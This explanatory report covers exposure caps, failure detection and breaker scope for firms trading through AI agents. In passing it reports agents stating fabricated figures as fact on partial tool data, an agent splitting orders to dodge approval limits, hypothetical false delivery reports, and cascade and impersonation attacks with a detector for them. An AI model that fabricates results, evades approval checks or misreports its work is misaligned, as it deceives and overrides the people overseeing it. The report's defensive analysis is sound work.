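Little's law helps to set the cap. Outstanding orders are like requests in progress, and delivery time is like response time. If the retailer normally places ten $500 orders a day and goods take two days to arrive, it has $10,000 outstanding on average, so a $10,000 cap would often block normal orders. If deliveries slow to four days, the same cap allows only five orders a day. The cap therefore limits the retailer's exposure to a struggling supplier to $10,000, even though its breaker hasn't tripped.

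The cap works only if the retailer measures exposure correctly. Suppose the supplier's agent reads bottles as cases of twelve. The retailer's records show 20 orders at $500 each, just within the cap, while the supplier is preparing invoices for $6,000 each, or $120,000 in all. The retailer must also decide what frees up room under the cap. If a delivery message from the supplier's agent is enough, an agent that falsely reports deliveries can keep taking orders indefinitely. Counting the goods at the retailer's own warehouse would be safer.

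Banks have worked under limits like this for years. According to *Large exposures*, by the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, the purpose is to stop the sudden failure of one counterparty from endangering a bank's solvency. The Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Large exposures standard*, gives the main limit as 25% of Tier 1 capital, the core funds a bank holds to absorb losses. Between two global systemically important banks, the limit is 15%. A bank that exceeds its limit must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach rapidly.

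A firm that trades through agents could borrow two ideas from these rules. It could base the cap on how much it can afford to lose, since a $10,000 loss might be trivial for Walmart but bankrupt a corner shop. It could also add up its exposures to connected counterparties, as banks do under their limit. A retailer with a separate $10,000 cap for each of three suppliers could lose $30,000 at once if all three have the same owner. The firm can often look up who owns a supplier, but it may not be able to tell that several suppliers rely on the same carrier.

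The Basel Committee also believes the limits can directly reduce the risk of contagion across the financial system, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication. A bank that survives a counterparty's failure doesn't pass the failure on to its own creditors. The same should be true of a retailer that loses $10,000 instead of $50,000 and can still pay its other suppliers.

### Idle capacity and honest surges

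Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* advises against bulkheads where a project can't accept less efficient use of resources. Erlang's formula can estimate the loss of efficiency. Suppose a supplier serves ten retailers, each with ten requests in progress on average. Giving each retailer a separate pool of 20 threads takes 200 threads in total, and about one request in 500 is refused. A single shared pool could achieve the same refusal rate with about 125 threads, because the retailers' busy moments rarely coincide. The bulkheads require 60% more threads, and on average half of the 200 are idle.

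Token buckets waste capacity too, because when one retailer sends nothing, the others still can't exceed their own limits. AWS warns in its guidance for agent systems that fixed limits can waste capacity when load is low and still fail to protect customers when it is high. Fair queuing instead serves customers in turn and shares out any capacity that one of them leaves unused. But a retailer whose unused share has gone to others may have to wait to get it back, and the wait could be long if they are using it for agent requests that last 20 seconds.

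The limits also reject requests from honest customers who suddenly need more. Google's *Managing Load* describes the 2016 launch of Pokémon GO on Google's cloud. The game's developer, Niantic, had tested its software at five times its most optimistic traffic estimate, but the real traffic was nearly 50 times the estimate. A rate limit at the tested level would have rejected about nine requests in ten, nearly all from people who wanted to play.

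After Niantic moved Pokémon GO to Google's global load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, the flood of requests and retries effectively halved the balancer's worldwide capacity and slowed other customers' services. Google's engineers moved the game to a separate pool of servers and enlarged the pool until it could handle the peak. Then, with Niantic's agreement, they limited how much of the game's traffic the balancer would accept, which let Niantic restore normal operation and add capacity. A bulkhead set up in advance would have protected the other customers, but one based on Niantic's forecast would have been far too small for the game.

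A firm can refuse fewer honest orders by raising limits as the counterparty builds a good record. Anthropic does this automatically as a customer's usage grows. However, a long good record doesn't rule out a faulty software update, and the counterparty with the best record would then have the highest limit.

Another option is to refuse the least important requests first. Google labels each internal request with one of four levels of criticality, and an overloaded server refuses the lowest level first. A supplier could likewise turn away routine restocking before urgent orders. But a retailer that chooses its own labels has a reason to mark everything urgent, so the supplier would probably have to charge more for urgent orders.

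## How can a breaker recognise an agent that answers but answers wrongly?

An exposure cap limits the losses a faulty counterparty can cause, but the fault continues until somebody notices it. A breaker could stop it sooner if it had evidence other than errors and timeouts. A supplier's agent that confirms an order in cases instead of bottles replies on time and in the correct format, so the evidence has to come from the content of the reply or from what happens later.

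### What a firm can see from its own side

A firm can monitor at least five signals without the counterparty's help:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | An agent stuck in a loop | A bad order sent at normal speed |
| Order size | A wrong unit or a misplaced decimal point | A large order split into small ones |
| Price against history | A bad pricing rule | The usual price for the wrong goods |
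| Failed validation | Missing fields, wrong totals, a confirmation that differs from the order | A false statement that fits the order |
| Reversals and disputes | Errors that got past the other four | Any error whose effects haven't arrived yet |

Validation would catch the mix-up over bottles if the retailer's software compared the confirmation with the order and found "case" instead of "bottle". But if the supplier's agent repeats "bottle" in its confirmation and then books cases in its own system, the retailer learns of the error only when the truck arrives, and by then it may have placed many more orders.

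Order size is hard to interpret, because a huge order can be a mistake or a response to real demand. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives invented examples of both. In one, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 products. In another, a forecasting agent picks up a real craze for old games consoles and predicts a 300% surge in demand, and an inventory agent places massive orders. A supplier would see an unusually large order in both cases. In a third example, an agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999 because orders above $10,000 need approval. Checking each order separately would miss this, but checking the daily total would catch it.

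### Why agents pass on bad input

A person would probably query an order for ten times the usual quantity. According to Reid and colleagues, an agent built on a language model typically accepts the flawed figure and works from it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often this happens. They gave four agents tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and set up a tool fault in each of 2,100 runs.

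When the system denied access to a file, the agents admitted failure in 78% of runs and stated a false answer as fact in 15%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they stated a false answer as fact in 38%. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the correct figure was $48,750. Incomplete data comes without an error message and looks like an ordinary result, so the agent has no obvious reason to repeat the request. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the request at most once.

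Telling the agents never to invent figures reduced false answers overall, but it didn't help with incomplete data, because the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing. When the agents didn't reason before acting, their rate of false answers on incomplete data rose from 38% to 52%. None of the four agents ran on the strongest models now available, but even the most accurate agent gave false answers in 27% of the runs with incomplete data.

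Faulty messages between agents can also cause failures that are hard to detect. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted communication within groups of agents and analysed 8,335 of the resulting failures. About 21% gave no immediate sign of trouble. Among failures caused by readable but incomplete messages, 76% gave no immediate sign, so a breaker that waited for an error would have missed about three quarters of them.

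Evidence that an agent is wrong is often available but goes unused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In most of them, the record already contained enough evidence to stop the run. The error was detected in only a third of the runs, and detecting it never led to its removal.

### Measuring influence between agents

One approach is to look at how strongly the agents influence each other, rather than whether any single message is correct. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses this approach to find cascade attacks, in which an attacker plants a malicious instruction or false data with one agent and the effects spread to others.

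CASPIAN tracks four channels: messages, shared memory, tools, and execution data such as delays and errors. After each turn, it estimates how much each agent's activity helps to predict what another agent does, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It puts the estimates into a matrix and calculates the matrix's two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is:

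gap = 1 − (second value ÷ largest value)

In normal work, one pattern dominates and the gap between it and the second pattern is wide. If their values are 10 and 2, the gap is 0.8, which is the difference divided by the larger value. In a cascade, influence grows and the second pattern gets closer to the first. If the values rise to 12 and 9, the gap shrinks to 0.25.

CASPIAN enters a watch state when the largest value and the sum of the two both grow while the gap shrinks. It raises an alarm immediately if the change is abrupt or involves several channels, provided that some path through the agents is strong at every link. Otherwise it waits for about 1 ÷ gap turns (four turns for a gap of 0.25) and raises the alarm if the watch condition held for at least half of them. Under the published formulas, almost any narrowing of the gap counts as abrupt, so in practice an immediate alarm depends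 on whether such a path exists.

The tests used 558 attacks and 169 harmless scenarios, each run in four multi-agent software frameworks. The table below gives the results for AutoGen, one of the four. The figures for attacks detected use a threshold at which each detector would flag 5% of harmless runs. CASPIAN's figure for detection within five turns counts the attacks for which it raised its first alert in that time, and doesn't use that threshold.

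| Detector | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |
| BlindGuard, the best rival that works during a run | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| A language model that reads the last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| A language model that reads the finished run | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| Prompt Guard 2, which filters single messages | 28.4% | 19.8% |

CASPIAN took an average of 1.5 to 2.7 turns to confirm a cascade after it began, depending on the framework and the set of tests. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a whole run. AutoGen had only 169 harmless runs, so 5% is about eight false alarms, and 169 runs are too few to show whether a detector could achieve a much lower rate.

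CASPIAN also needs access to every channel of a system that one operator runs. No firm has that access across a market, since a retailer sees only the messages it exchanges with its own suppliers. When Venkatesh and colleagues limited CASPIAN to messages, detection fell from 79.0% to 61.2% across all the frameworks. This limited version still had access to the messages between every pair of agents, so a single retailer would probably do worse.

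### Learned monitors and fixed checks

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared two kinds of detector on the same runs. A monitor that had learned normal agent behaviour from healthy runs caught 54% of failures, but it also flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). A fixed check that recalculated each total from the figures the agent had received caught 60% of failures and flagged no healthy runs. Adding a second fixed check, that the agent had made every required call, raised the share of failures caught to 96%. When Dubey tested both checks, unchanged, on 120 new runs, they caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

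Fixed checks work well when the right answer follows from data the firm already holds. An agent's behaviour doesn't reveal that a plausible number is wrong, so detecting the error requires a reference outside the agent. A retailer can check a supplier's confirmation against its own order, but it has no data for checking a promise to deliver on Tuesday.

Language models don't fill this gap. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several models detailed records of runs in which agents communicated over Agent2Agent. The model that was best at diagnosing faults correctly identified 22 of 25 fault-free runs. Its top three guesses included the right fault in 24 of 25 cases when a tool had failed outright, but in only 4 of 25 when a tool had returned corrupted output. Three smaller models became slightly worse at recognising corrupted output when they also received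 a fault-free run of the same task for comparison. As in Dubey's tests, the records came from inside the operator's own system.

Learned monitors also go out of date. Dubey moved a monitor to agents built on a different model without recalibrating it, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. A supplier could cause the same problem for its customers by changing the model behind its selling agent without notice.

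Outsiders can sometimes detect such a change. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for inputs where a model's two most likely next words are almost tied. Even a slight change to the model then alters how often each word appears. They found suitable inputs for most of the 131 commercial services they tried. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a service secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The test needs a copy of the advertised model, and its false-alarm rate reached 6.9% on one of 26 services that used only the advertised model.

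A retailer could use the first test to decide when to recalibrate its monitor, but a change of model would be a poor reason to trip a breaker, since the new model may be better than the old one. Both tests also require access to the model itself, and a selling agent may answer only questions about orders.

### Five false trips a day

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a firm checks each of its 200 counterparties every hour, and each counterparty has one real fault a year. The detector catches 90% of real faults and flags a healthy counterparty in 0.1% of checks.

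false trips = 200 × 24 × 0.001 = 4.8 a day

justified trips = 200 × 0.9 ÷ 365 = 0.49 a day

share justified = 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 4.8) = 9%

Over a year, the firm would have 1,752 false trips and 180 justified ones. It would wrongly cut off a typical supplier about nine times, though that supplier would have only one real fault.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for hackers, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same applies to the firm's detector. Catching every fault instead of 90% would raise the share of justified trips only from 9% to 10%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 51%.

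The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% an hour, or about 2.4% a day, is lower than the rate in CASPIAN's test setting. If the firm treated each counterparty's day as one run and accepted 5% false alarms, it would have ten false trips a day, and fewer than 5% of all trips would be justified.

Dubey's fixed checks look much better, but raising no false alarms in 63 runs is weak evidence of a very low rate. A detector that raises none in *n* independent trials may still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. For 63 runs, that is 4.8%. Another of Dubey's checks tests whether a tool's reply has one of the forms the tool can return. A firm could test a supplier's messages in the same way. This check raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, so its true rate could still be as high as 0.16%. It caught only 46% of the runs with corrupted content.

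For 90% of its trips to be justified, the firm could have no more than 20 false trips a year, or one in about 88,000 checks. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 263,000 checks without a false alarm. At 4,800 checks a day, the firm could collect that many in 55 days by running the detector without letting it trip any breakers. In practice it would need longer, because two checks on the same supplier an hour apart aren't independent.

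### Requiring a second signal

The firm could trip only when two signals agree. Suppose each has the same accuracy as the detector above. If they err independently, both give a false alarm in only one check in a million, and both catch a real fault 81% of the time. False alarms often have a common cause, though. A holiday rush raises a retailer's request rate and its order sizes together. The benefit depends on how often a false alarm on the first signal coincides with one on the second:

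| Rule | False trips a year | Justified trips a year | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1,752 | 180 | 9% |
| Two signals, independent | 2 | 162 | 99% |
| Two signals, 10% of false alarms coincide | 175 | 162 | 48% |
| Two signals, half of false alarms coincide | 876 | 162 | 16% |

Repeating the same check an hour later adds little evidence that an agent is answering wrongly, because an order that looked odd the first time will still look odd. Checking two measures of volume is only slightly better, because a holiday rush can raise both. An unusual total combined with a mismatch between the order and the confirmation would be much stronger evidence, because a rush doesn't cause mismatches.

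The two signals also have to respond to the same faults. In Dubey's tests, a language model that reviewed the runs found every case in which an agent had drifted from its task, but only 18% of those with corrupted content. The learned monitor found all the corrupted cases. A breaker that required both to agree would catch at most 18% of the corrupted cases. If either one could trip the breaker, it would catch them all, but it would also trip on false alarms from both.

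### Throttling on suspicion

Tripping on one signal produces nearly ten false trips for every justified one, so it is worthwhile only if a justified trip saves at least about ten times what a false one costs. If a justified trip saves the whole $10,000 exposure cap, a false trip must cost less than about $1,000. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* finds that false alarms make it costly to respond to every alarm, but that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that wait before responding.

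A firm can also make its first response milder. If every false trip cuts off a counterparty for eight hours, until someone reviews it, 4.8 false trips a day lose the firm 38 hours of trading a day across its 200 counterparties. If an alarm instead halves the counterparty's order limit for an hour, the daily loss is equivalent to 2.4 hours. A faulty agent can still trade during that hour, so the firm should also cap the agent's new orders, perhaps at $1,000.

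The firm would then cut off a counterparty only on proof, such as a delivery of the wrong goods or a charge it never agreed to. A mismatched confirmation could be a simple slip, so the retailer's agent should query it first. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar approach useful inside one system. Their first monitor used a language model to judge whether answers were fabricated, and rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. Their final version checked answers mainly with ordinary code and let the agent revise a rejected answer once. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56% of runs, and false ones fell from 17% to 11%. But on incomplete data, false answers fell only from 38% to 32%, because many were consistent with the data the agent had received.

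The query should specify the error. When Dubey sent failed runs back to an earlier step and named the check they had failed, 45% then succeeded, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again. Between firms, however, naming the check also shows a dishonest counterparty what to get around. A faulty agent may also repeat its mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that agents could recover missing evidence only if an unaffected route to it remained, so a retailer may have to check the supplier's stock system or phone its staff.

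At this scale, a person could review every alarm. The firm would have about 5.3 a day, which would take 80 minutes at 15 minutes each. But when nine alarms in ten are false, people tend to stop looking closely. If the breaker required two signals before raising an alarm, and 10% of false alarms still triggered both, the firm would have less than one alarm a day, and about half of those would be real. The reviewer should also consider that an outsider may have provoked the alarm, for example by sending absurd orders in a healthy retailer's name.

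## How much of a counterparty should one breaker cut off?

A breaker that trips for a good reason can still do harm if it cuts off too much. Suppose a supplier runs separate agents for prices, deliveries and returns, and the pricing agent fails. A retailer's breaker might block only the pricing agent or every agent the supplier has. A breaker's scope is what it covers, and a firm has to choose it in advance, usually without knowing how its counterparty's systems fit together.

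### Jane, Tracy and the Aarons

Brooker argues that breakers conflict with how engineers build large systems. Engineers divide these systems so that one part can fail while the rest keeps working, but a breaker may respond to that failure by treating the whole system as down. His example is a database that splits its records by first letter across three servers (A to H, I to R, and S to Z). When a convention for people called Aaron comes to town and everybody tries to sign up, the A to H server overloads, but requests about Jane and Tracy still work.

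Suppose 60% of requests go to the overloaded server, which fails 90% of them. The database as a whole fails 54% of requests, so a breaker with a 50% threshold trips and refuses even the 40% of requests that the other two servers would have answered. If only a third of requests went to the overloaded server, the overall failure rate would be 30%. The breaker would stay closed, and callers would keep adding to the overload. Brooker's point is that the breaker doesn't help in either case.

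A separate breaker for each server would solve this, but the caller would have to know which data each server holds. Brooker thinks callers don't know enough about the internals of the systems they call to predict whether a particular request will work, and mostly shouldn't know. If the database's operators moved the letter H to the second server, every caller would be using the wrong breaker for H.

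The objection applies to the supplier with the faulty pricing agent. If a retailer has one breaker for the whole supplier, the pricing agent's failures can trip it and stop the retailer from asking the delivery agent where its paid-for goods are. This depends on the retailer's mix of requests. A retailer that mostly asks for prices will trip its breaker, while one that mostly tracks deliveries may not, even though the fault is the same.

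Unlike Brooker's caller, the retailer knows whether it is asking for a price or a delivery date, so it can keep a breaker for each. It can't see divisions inside the pricing agent, so it couldn't tell, for example, that only the prices of garden furniture were wrong. A broad breaker is sometimes the right one. If an intruder has taken over the pricing agent, the retailer has good reason to distrust the delivery agent too.

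### Audible and DoorDash

Meiklejohn and colleagues describe an outage at the audiobook company Audible between 2017 and 2018. The descriptive data for one audiobook was missing, although the recording was there. Audible's programmers hadn't planned for this, so the system returned a generic error. The phone app treated the error as temporary and retried, and when the retries failed, users tried again themselves. The audiobook was popular, so these requests used up Audible's computing capacity and the application failed. A breaker for that one audiobook could have prevented the outage, but one for all audiobook requests would have caused an outage of its own.

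They also classified the breakers in widely used software by where programmers attach them, because the position usually determines which failures the breaker counts together:

| Position of the breaker | Calls that share one failure count |
|---|---|
| At a single call in the code | Calls made from that line |
| Around a function | Every call made through the function |
| On a client, the object that handles the connection to a service | Every call made through the client |
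| In a proxy outside the program | Every call to the service |

Programmers can install a breaker by hand, or a library can add it automatically. A library protects code even when the programmers would have forgotten the breaker. But they may not know the breaker exists, in which case they won't notice when a change to the code widens the breaker's scope.

A breaker can easily cut off more than the part that failed, as a simplified example from DoorDash shows. An ordering service calls a payment service to create, change and cancel payments. To avoid writing similar code three times, a programmer puts all three calls in one function with a breaker around it. If cancellation starts failing, the breaker also stops customers from placing new orders. Giving each call its own function and breaker prevents this, but it goes against programmers' habit of reusing code.

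DoorDash's own library counts failures separately for each method of each service, so a fault in cancellation wouldn't affect new orders. Even a single method can be too broad, as when a bug in one type of order broke cancellation for every type. In a simplified version of the incident, takeout and delivery orders use the same cancellation method and differ only in a value that the caller passes. A breaker that counts by method adds their failures together, so failed takeout cancellations also block delivery cancellations.

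Two other incidents at DoorDash could happen in much the same way between firms. In one, a bot crawling the company's website sent malformed requests. A service deep inside the system rejected them as bad requests, but the next service reported the rejection as an internal error. A third service counted these errors until its breaker opened and cut off other users. Similarly, one retailer's malformed orders could trip the breaker on a supplier's requests to a healthy carrier, and the supplier's other customers would lose their transport.

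In the other incident, a service called four others at once. When one of the four failed, the caller cancelled the remaining calls, and a breaker counted a cancellation as a failure by a service that had never received the request. A retailer that asks several suppliers for quotes at once, and cancels the rest when one fails, could likewise count failures against healthy suppliers.

### Breakers that know more about each request

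Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed two finer designs, though they had not yet built or tested either one.

A path-sensitive breaker blocks requests according to the chain of calls that led to them. Suppose retailers W and X both order from supplier Y, which books transport with carrier Z, and only bookings that originate with W cause errors at Z. An ordinary breaker between Y and Z would block both retailers' bookings, whereas a path-sensitive one would count errors separately for W and X and block only W's. For this to work, every service has to pass along a record of the path, and programmers have to give different kinds of work different method names so that the path distinguishes them.

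A context-sensitive breaker looks at the contents of the request, such as whether an order is for takeout or delivery. It works with existing code that handles both kinds of order through the same path. But somebody has to choose which contents matter. If the breaker separated requests by customer number, for example, each count might include only one or two calls, and the breaker would hardly ever trip. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider this design to have higher overhead and recommend it mainly for older code that programmers haven't yet been able to restructure.

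The preference probably reverses between firms. A retailer knows what its own requests contain, so it can separate them by product line or type of order without anyone's help, but it can't trace their path beyond its supplier. A firm does know its immediate customers, so supplier Y could still keep separate counts for W and X.

### The price of a narrow scope

Narrow breakers take longer to detect a fault that affects the whole firm, because each one counts only some of the failures. Suppose a retailer sends a supplier 60 requests an hour, spread evenly over three types of request (prices, deliveries and returns) and four product lines. Every breaker trips after ten failures. If the supplier goes down completely, a single breaker for the whole firm trips after ten minutes and ten failed requests. With a breaker for each of the 12 combinations, each one handles five requests an hour, so they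 take two hours to trip, and by then 120 requests have failed.

Meiklejohn and colleagues list this effect on detection speed as an open research question. One possible answer is for the retailer to keep the 12 narrow breakers and add one for the whole firm that trips after ten failures spanning all three types of request. In a complete outage, the firm-wide breaker would still trip after about ten minutes. If only the pricing agent failed, the firm-wide breaker would stay closed and the narrow breakers would handle the fault.

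A trip at either level may leave half-finished deals stuck, so the breaker should still let through status checks and cancellation requests for existing orders. A2A (the Agent2Agent protocol) doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed, however.

### What identifies a counterparty

Inside one company, a breaker can use the name of a service as its key. Between firms there are at least five possible keys:

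| Key | What one trip stops | How the fault can return |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Every agent the company runs | Through a sister company or a reseller |
| Agent | One agent | Through the company's other agents, or a new one |
| Model version | Agents of any company that run on that model | After a change of model, if the fault was in the agent's instructions |
| Request type | One kind of request | In another kind, such as an invoice with the same wrong unit |
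| Credential | Whatever uses that password, key or token | With a new credential |

*Subjects, Not Authors*, by Lee and Lee (2026) of Korea Trade Network, which handles electronic trade documents, explains why the legal entity matters. An agent has no legal personality, its owner can create or delete it at will, and it can delegate work to agents that the other side has never heard of. A firm signs a contract with an organisation it can sue, but the program that handles the data may be three delegations away.

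Lee and Lee therefore want the system to check each action against the agreement between the two organisations. Revoking the agreement would end the authority of every agent that relies on it, as long as the system checks for revocation before each action. They compare this with a system that verifies an agent's credential once, when it admits the agent, and cuts the agent off by revoking that credential. A retailer could use the first approach to build a firm-wide breaker that suspends the agreement when tripped.

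### Identity in the agent protocols

The two sides of a deal get different information about each other. Under A2A, the agent that receives requests publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes it. The card must include the agent's name, version and a list of its skills. Naming the organisation behind the agent is optional, and so is a digital signature. The standard card has no field for the language model the agent runs on, so a retailer can't key a breaker to the model version unless the supplier discloses it voluntarily.

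Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains that a signature protects an agent's card against tampering but doesn't establish who owns the agent. The reader of the card still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the signing key, and A2A has no standard registry of agents where the reader could look up the owner. Ghumare describes an attack in which a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the web address. A retailer that identified agents by name in its breakers could then blame the wrong supplier for the impostor's failures.

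The web address is a better key, and A2A advises callers to verify the certificate of the server behind it. But one address can serve many agents, distinguished by a routing label called the tenant. If a dozen small suppliers rent their selling agents from the same platform, a breaker keyed to the address could cut off all twelve because one is faulty. Adding the tenant to the key avoids this, although A2A leaves the label's format and meaning to the platform.

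The supplier identifies the retailer by its credentials instead. A2A requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request, but the caller obtains its credentials outside the protocol, for example when the supplier opens an account for it. The supplier's best chance to record which company holds the credentials is when the caller obtains them. A2A recommends changing credentials periodically, so if the supplier applied its limits to each credential separately, a faulty buying agent would start with a clean record after each change.

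The IETF draft *AI-Auth* (2026) would base agent authentication on existing standards for identifying running programs and granting them access. Even if the draft becomes a standard, a firm would still have to work out which programs belong to the same company.

The other widely used protocol, Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, connects agents to tools such as databases and ordering systems. Programmers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. Its July 2026 version removed sessions, which had tied a series of requests together. According to MCP's list of changes, callers should instead identify themselves in each request. In the examples in MCP's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), the identification is just an application's name and version, such as "my-app" and "1.0". The application's programmer chooses both, so they are useful for finding faults but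 a weak basis for deciding which caller to limit.

Access credentials are stronger, but a caller may be able to get new ones easily. According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, the July version deprecated a mechanism that let a program obtain an ID without a person registering it. If a server still offers it, a program blocked under one ID could get another within seconds.

### Refusals and rate limits

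A2A has a separate status for tasks that an agent has decided not to perform, so a retailer's breaker can easily exclude "out of stock" responses from its failure count. Refusals caused by rate limits are harder to classify because A2A puts them in the same category as lost database connections and doesn't require advice on when to retry. A breaker that counts every error in this category would count failures against the supplier even when the retailer caused them by sending too many requests.

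The A2A protocol recommends rate limits on all operations but doesn't require them, and it allows different limits for different operations or classes of user. For agents that deal with other organisations, A2A's developers strongly recommend separate management software to apply limits and quotas. The software company Diagrid's *making agent to agent a2a communication secure and reliable with dapr* likewise describes retries, timeouts and circuit breakers as features that A2A lacks and another product has to provide. Diagrid wrote the post to promote such a product, but the specification supports this description.

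The tools that fill these gaps mostly don't apply their controls firm by firm. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends an automatic cut-off for every outside dependency, with retry and timeout settings for each tool. EFFGEN, the toolkit by Srivastava and colleagues, supports both protocols, but it coordinates rate limits across the companies that supply its language models and applies its lists of permitted actions to individual tools.

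Cutting off each tool separately partly answers Brooker's objection. If a retailer's programmers register the supplier's price request and delivery request as two tools, a fault in one leaves the other available. But AWS also recommends a list of fallbacks for critical tools, and a tool's name doesn't show who owns it. A retailer could therefore cut off a supplier's faulty ordering tool and fall back on another tool that sends orders to the same faulty agent.

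ADK-Rust's *mcp-a2a 1.1.0*, a small open-source project, comes closer to what a firm needs. Its example limits each remote agent to 60 requests a minute and five simultaneous connections, but a counterparty with ten agents could still send 600 requests a minute. Anthropic's organisation-wide limits avoid this because Anthropic opens the accounts and can see which keys belong to each one. A firm that uses the AWS or ADK-Rust settings has to keep its own record of which tools, agents and credentials belong to which company.

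### Returning under another name

When each breaker covers only one of a counterparty's identities, the potential loss rises with the number of identities. Suppose a retailer's breaker trips after three bad orders of $500 each, a loss of $1,500. The supplier runs eight selling agents, and a software update gives all of them the same bug. One breaker for the whole firm would limit the loss to $1,500, but separate breakers for the eight agents could let it reach $12,000. A dishonest supplier could also create a new agent after each trip, and the retailer would lose another $1,500 each time.

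A wide scope has the opposite cost. If only one of the eight agents is faulty, a firm-wide trip also cuts off seven healthy ones. Suppose the retailer would earn $500 from each healthy agent while the breaker is open. Cutting off another agent saves $1,500 if that agent shares the fault and loses $500 if it doesn't. The retailer should therefore cut it off if the chance of a shared fault is above 25%:

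break-even chance = 500 ÷ (500 + 1,500) = 25%

The version numbers on the Agent Cards help somewhat in estimating that chance, since agents with the same version are more likely to share a bug. A second agent with the same fault is better evidence, so the retailer could start with a breaker for each agent and widen the scope to the whole firm when a second breaker trips. If the eight agents failed one after another, the retailer would lose $3,000 instead of $12,000, and a fault in a single agent would leave the other seven available. But if all eight failed at once, the wider breaker would trip too late to save much.

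An exposure cap doesn't depend on spotting the pattern. A $10,000 cap on the whole company limits the loss however many agents the company creates, as long as the retailer knows whose they are. When money changes hands, the retailer usually can tell, because it has to pay somebody, and a bank account or tax number is harder to replace than an agent's name. The retailer could therefore apply its exposure cap to the legal entity and its breakers to individual agents or types of request.

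None of these keys helps against an agent that doesn't present itself as a trading partner. According to Lee and Lee, the agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, got in through unknown software flaws and publicly exposed credentials. They weren't identified as counterparties, so a counterparty breaker would have had no record to match them against.

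## When do local breakers stop a cascade?

A firm can choose sensible thresholds, limits and scopes for its own counterparties and still suffer from a failure that began three firms away. Purely local action may still work because a cascade has to cross one link at a time, and some firm controls each link. If enough firms weaken their own links, the failure should die out early, even without coordination. How well this works depends on whether the failure spreads as extra load or as wrong information.

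### How retries multiply

Suppose a shopper's agent orders from a retailer's agent, which orders from a supplier's agent, which books transport with a carrier's agent. At each of these three steps, the caller retries a failed request up to three times. If half of all attempts fail, then out of 100 requests the caller repeats 50, then 25, then 12.5, and sends 187.5 in total. In general, if attempts fail with probability *p* and the caller makes up to *n* retries, the load at one step grows by this factor:

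1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ = (1 − pⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − p)

Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, call this the retry amplification factor. With a failure rate of *p* = 0.5 and three retries, it is 1.875. If all three steps fail at that rate, the factors multiply to 1.875³, and the carrier receives about 6.6 requests for every order. At a failure rate of 30%, it would receive 2.85.

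The 6.6 figure assumes failures at every step. If only the carrier is failing half its requests, it gets about twice its normal load, and the supplier's retries hide most of the failures from the retailer because all four attempts fail only once in 16. In a complete outage, every attempt fails, so each step multiplies the load by four and the carrier gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests per order. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but an overloaded carrier is likely to fail more often as the retries arrive.

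Because the factors multiply, each firm can reduce the total on its own. In the 6.6 example, if only the supplier stops retrying, the carrier's load falls to 1.875², or about 3.5 times normal. If every firm limits its retries to 10% of its original requests, the load can't exceed 1.1³, or about 1.33 times normal, however bad the failure is. Envoy and Linkerd, a similar proxy, already offer such caps.

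Many programmers don't seem to use such limits. Mehan and Saluja searched 200 popular open-source Python projects and found 113 retry settings in 23 of them. In 35 of the settings the program retried immediately, and only one setting randomised the delay. Of the 73 that stated a maximum, 32 allowed more than five retries. None of the 23 projects coordinated its retries with another service.

### Five services in a row

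Mehan and Saluja then simulated a chain of five services, from a shop's web interface down to its database. Each service could handle 1,000 requests a second and normally received 500. They tested three faults, with 100 trials for each combination of fault and strategy. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded:

| Strategy | One service fails 50% of requests | Two services worsen from 10% to 70% failures | Three services fail 60% of requests |
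|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 71.7% | 65.4% | 55.4% |
| Up to three retries, with growing random delays | 61.0% | 55.1% | 41.5% |
| Adaptive retry budget | 70.8% | 64.4% | 54.9% |

(The success rates are too high for faults that lasted throughout, so the faults probably covered only part of each run.)

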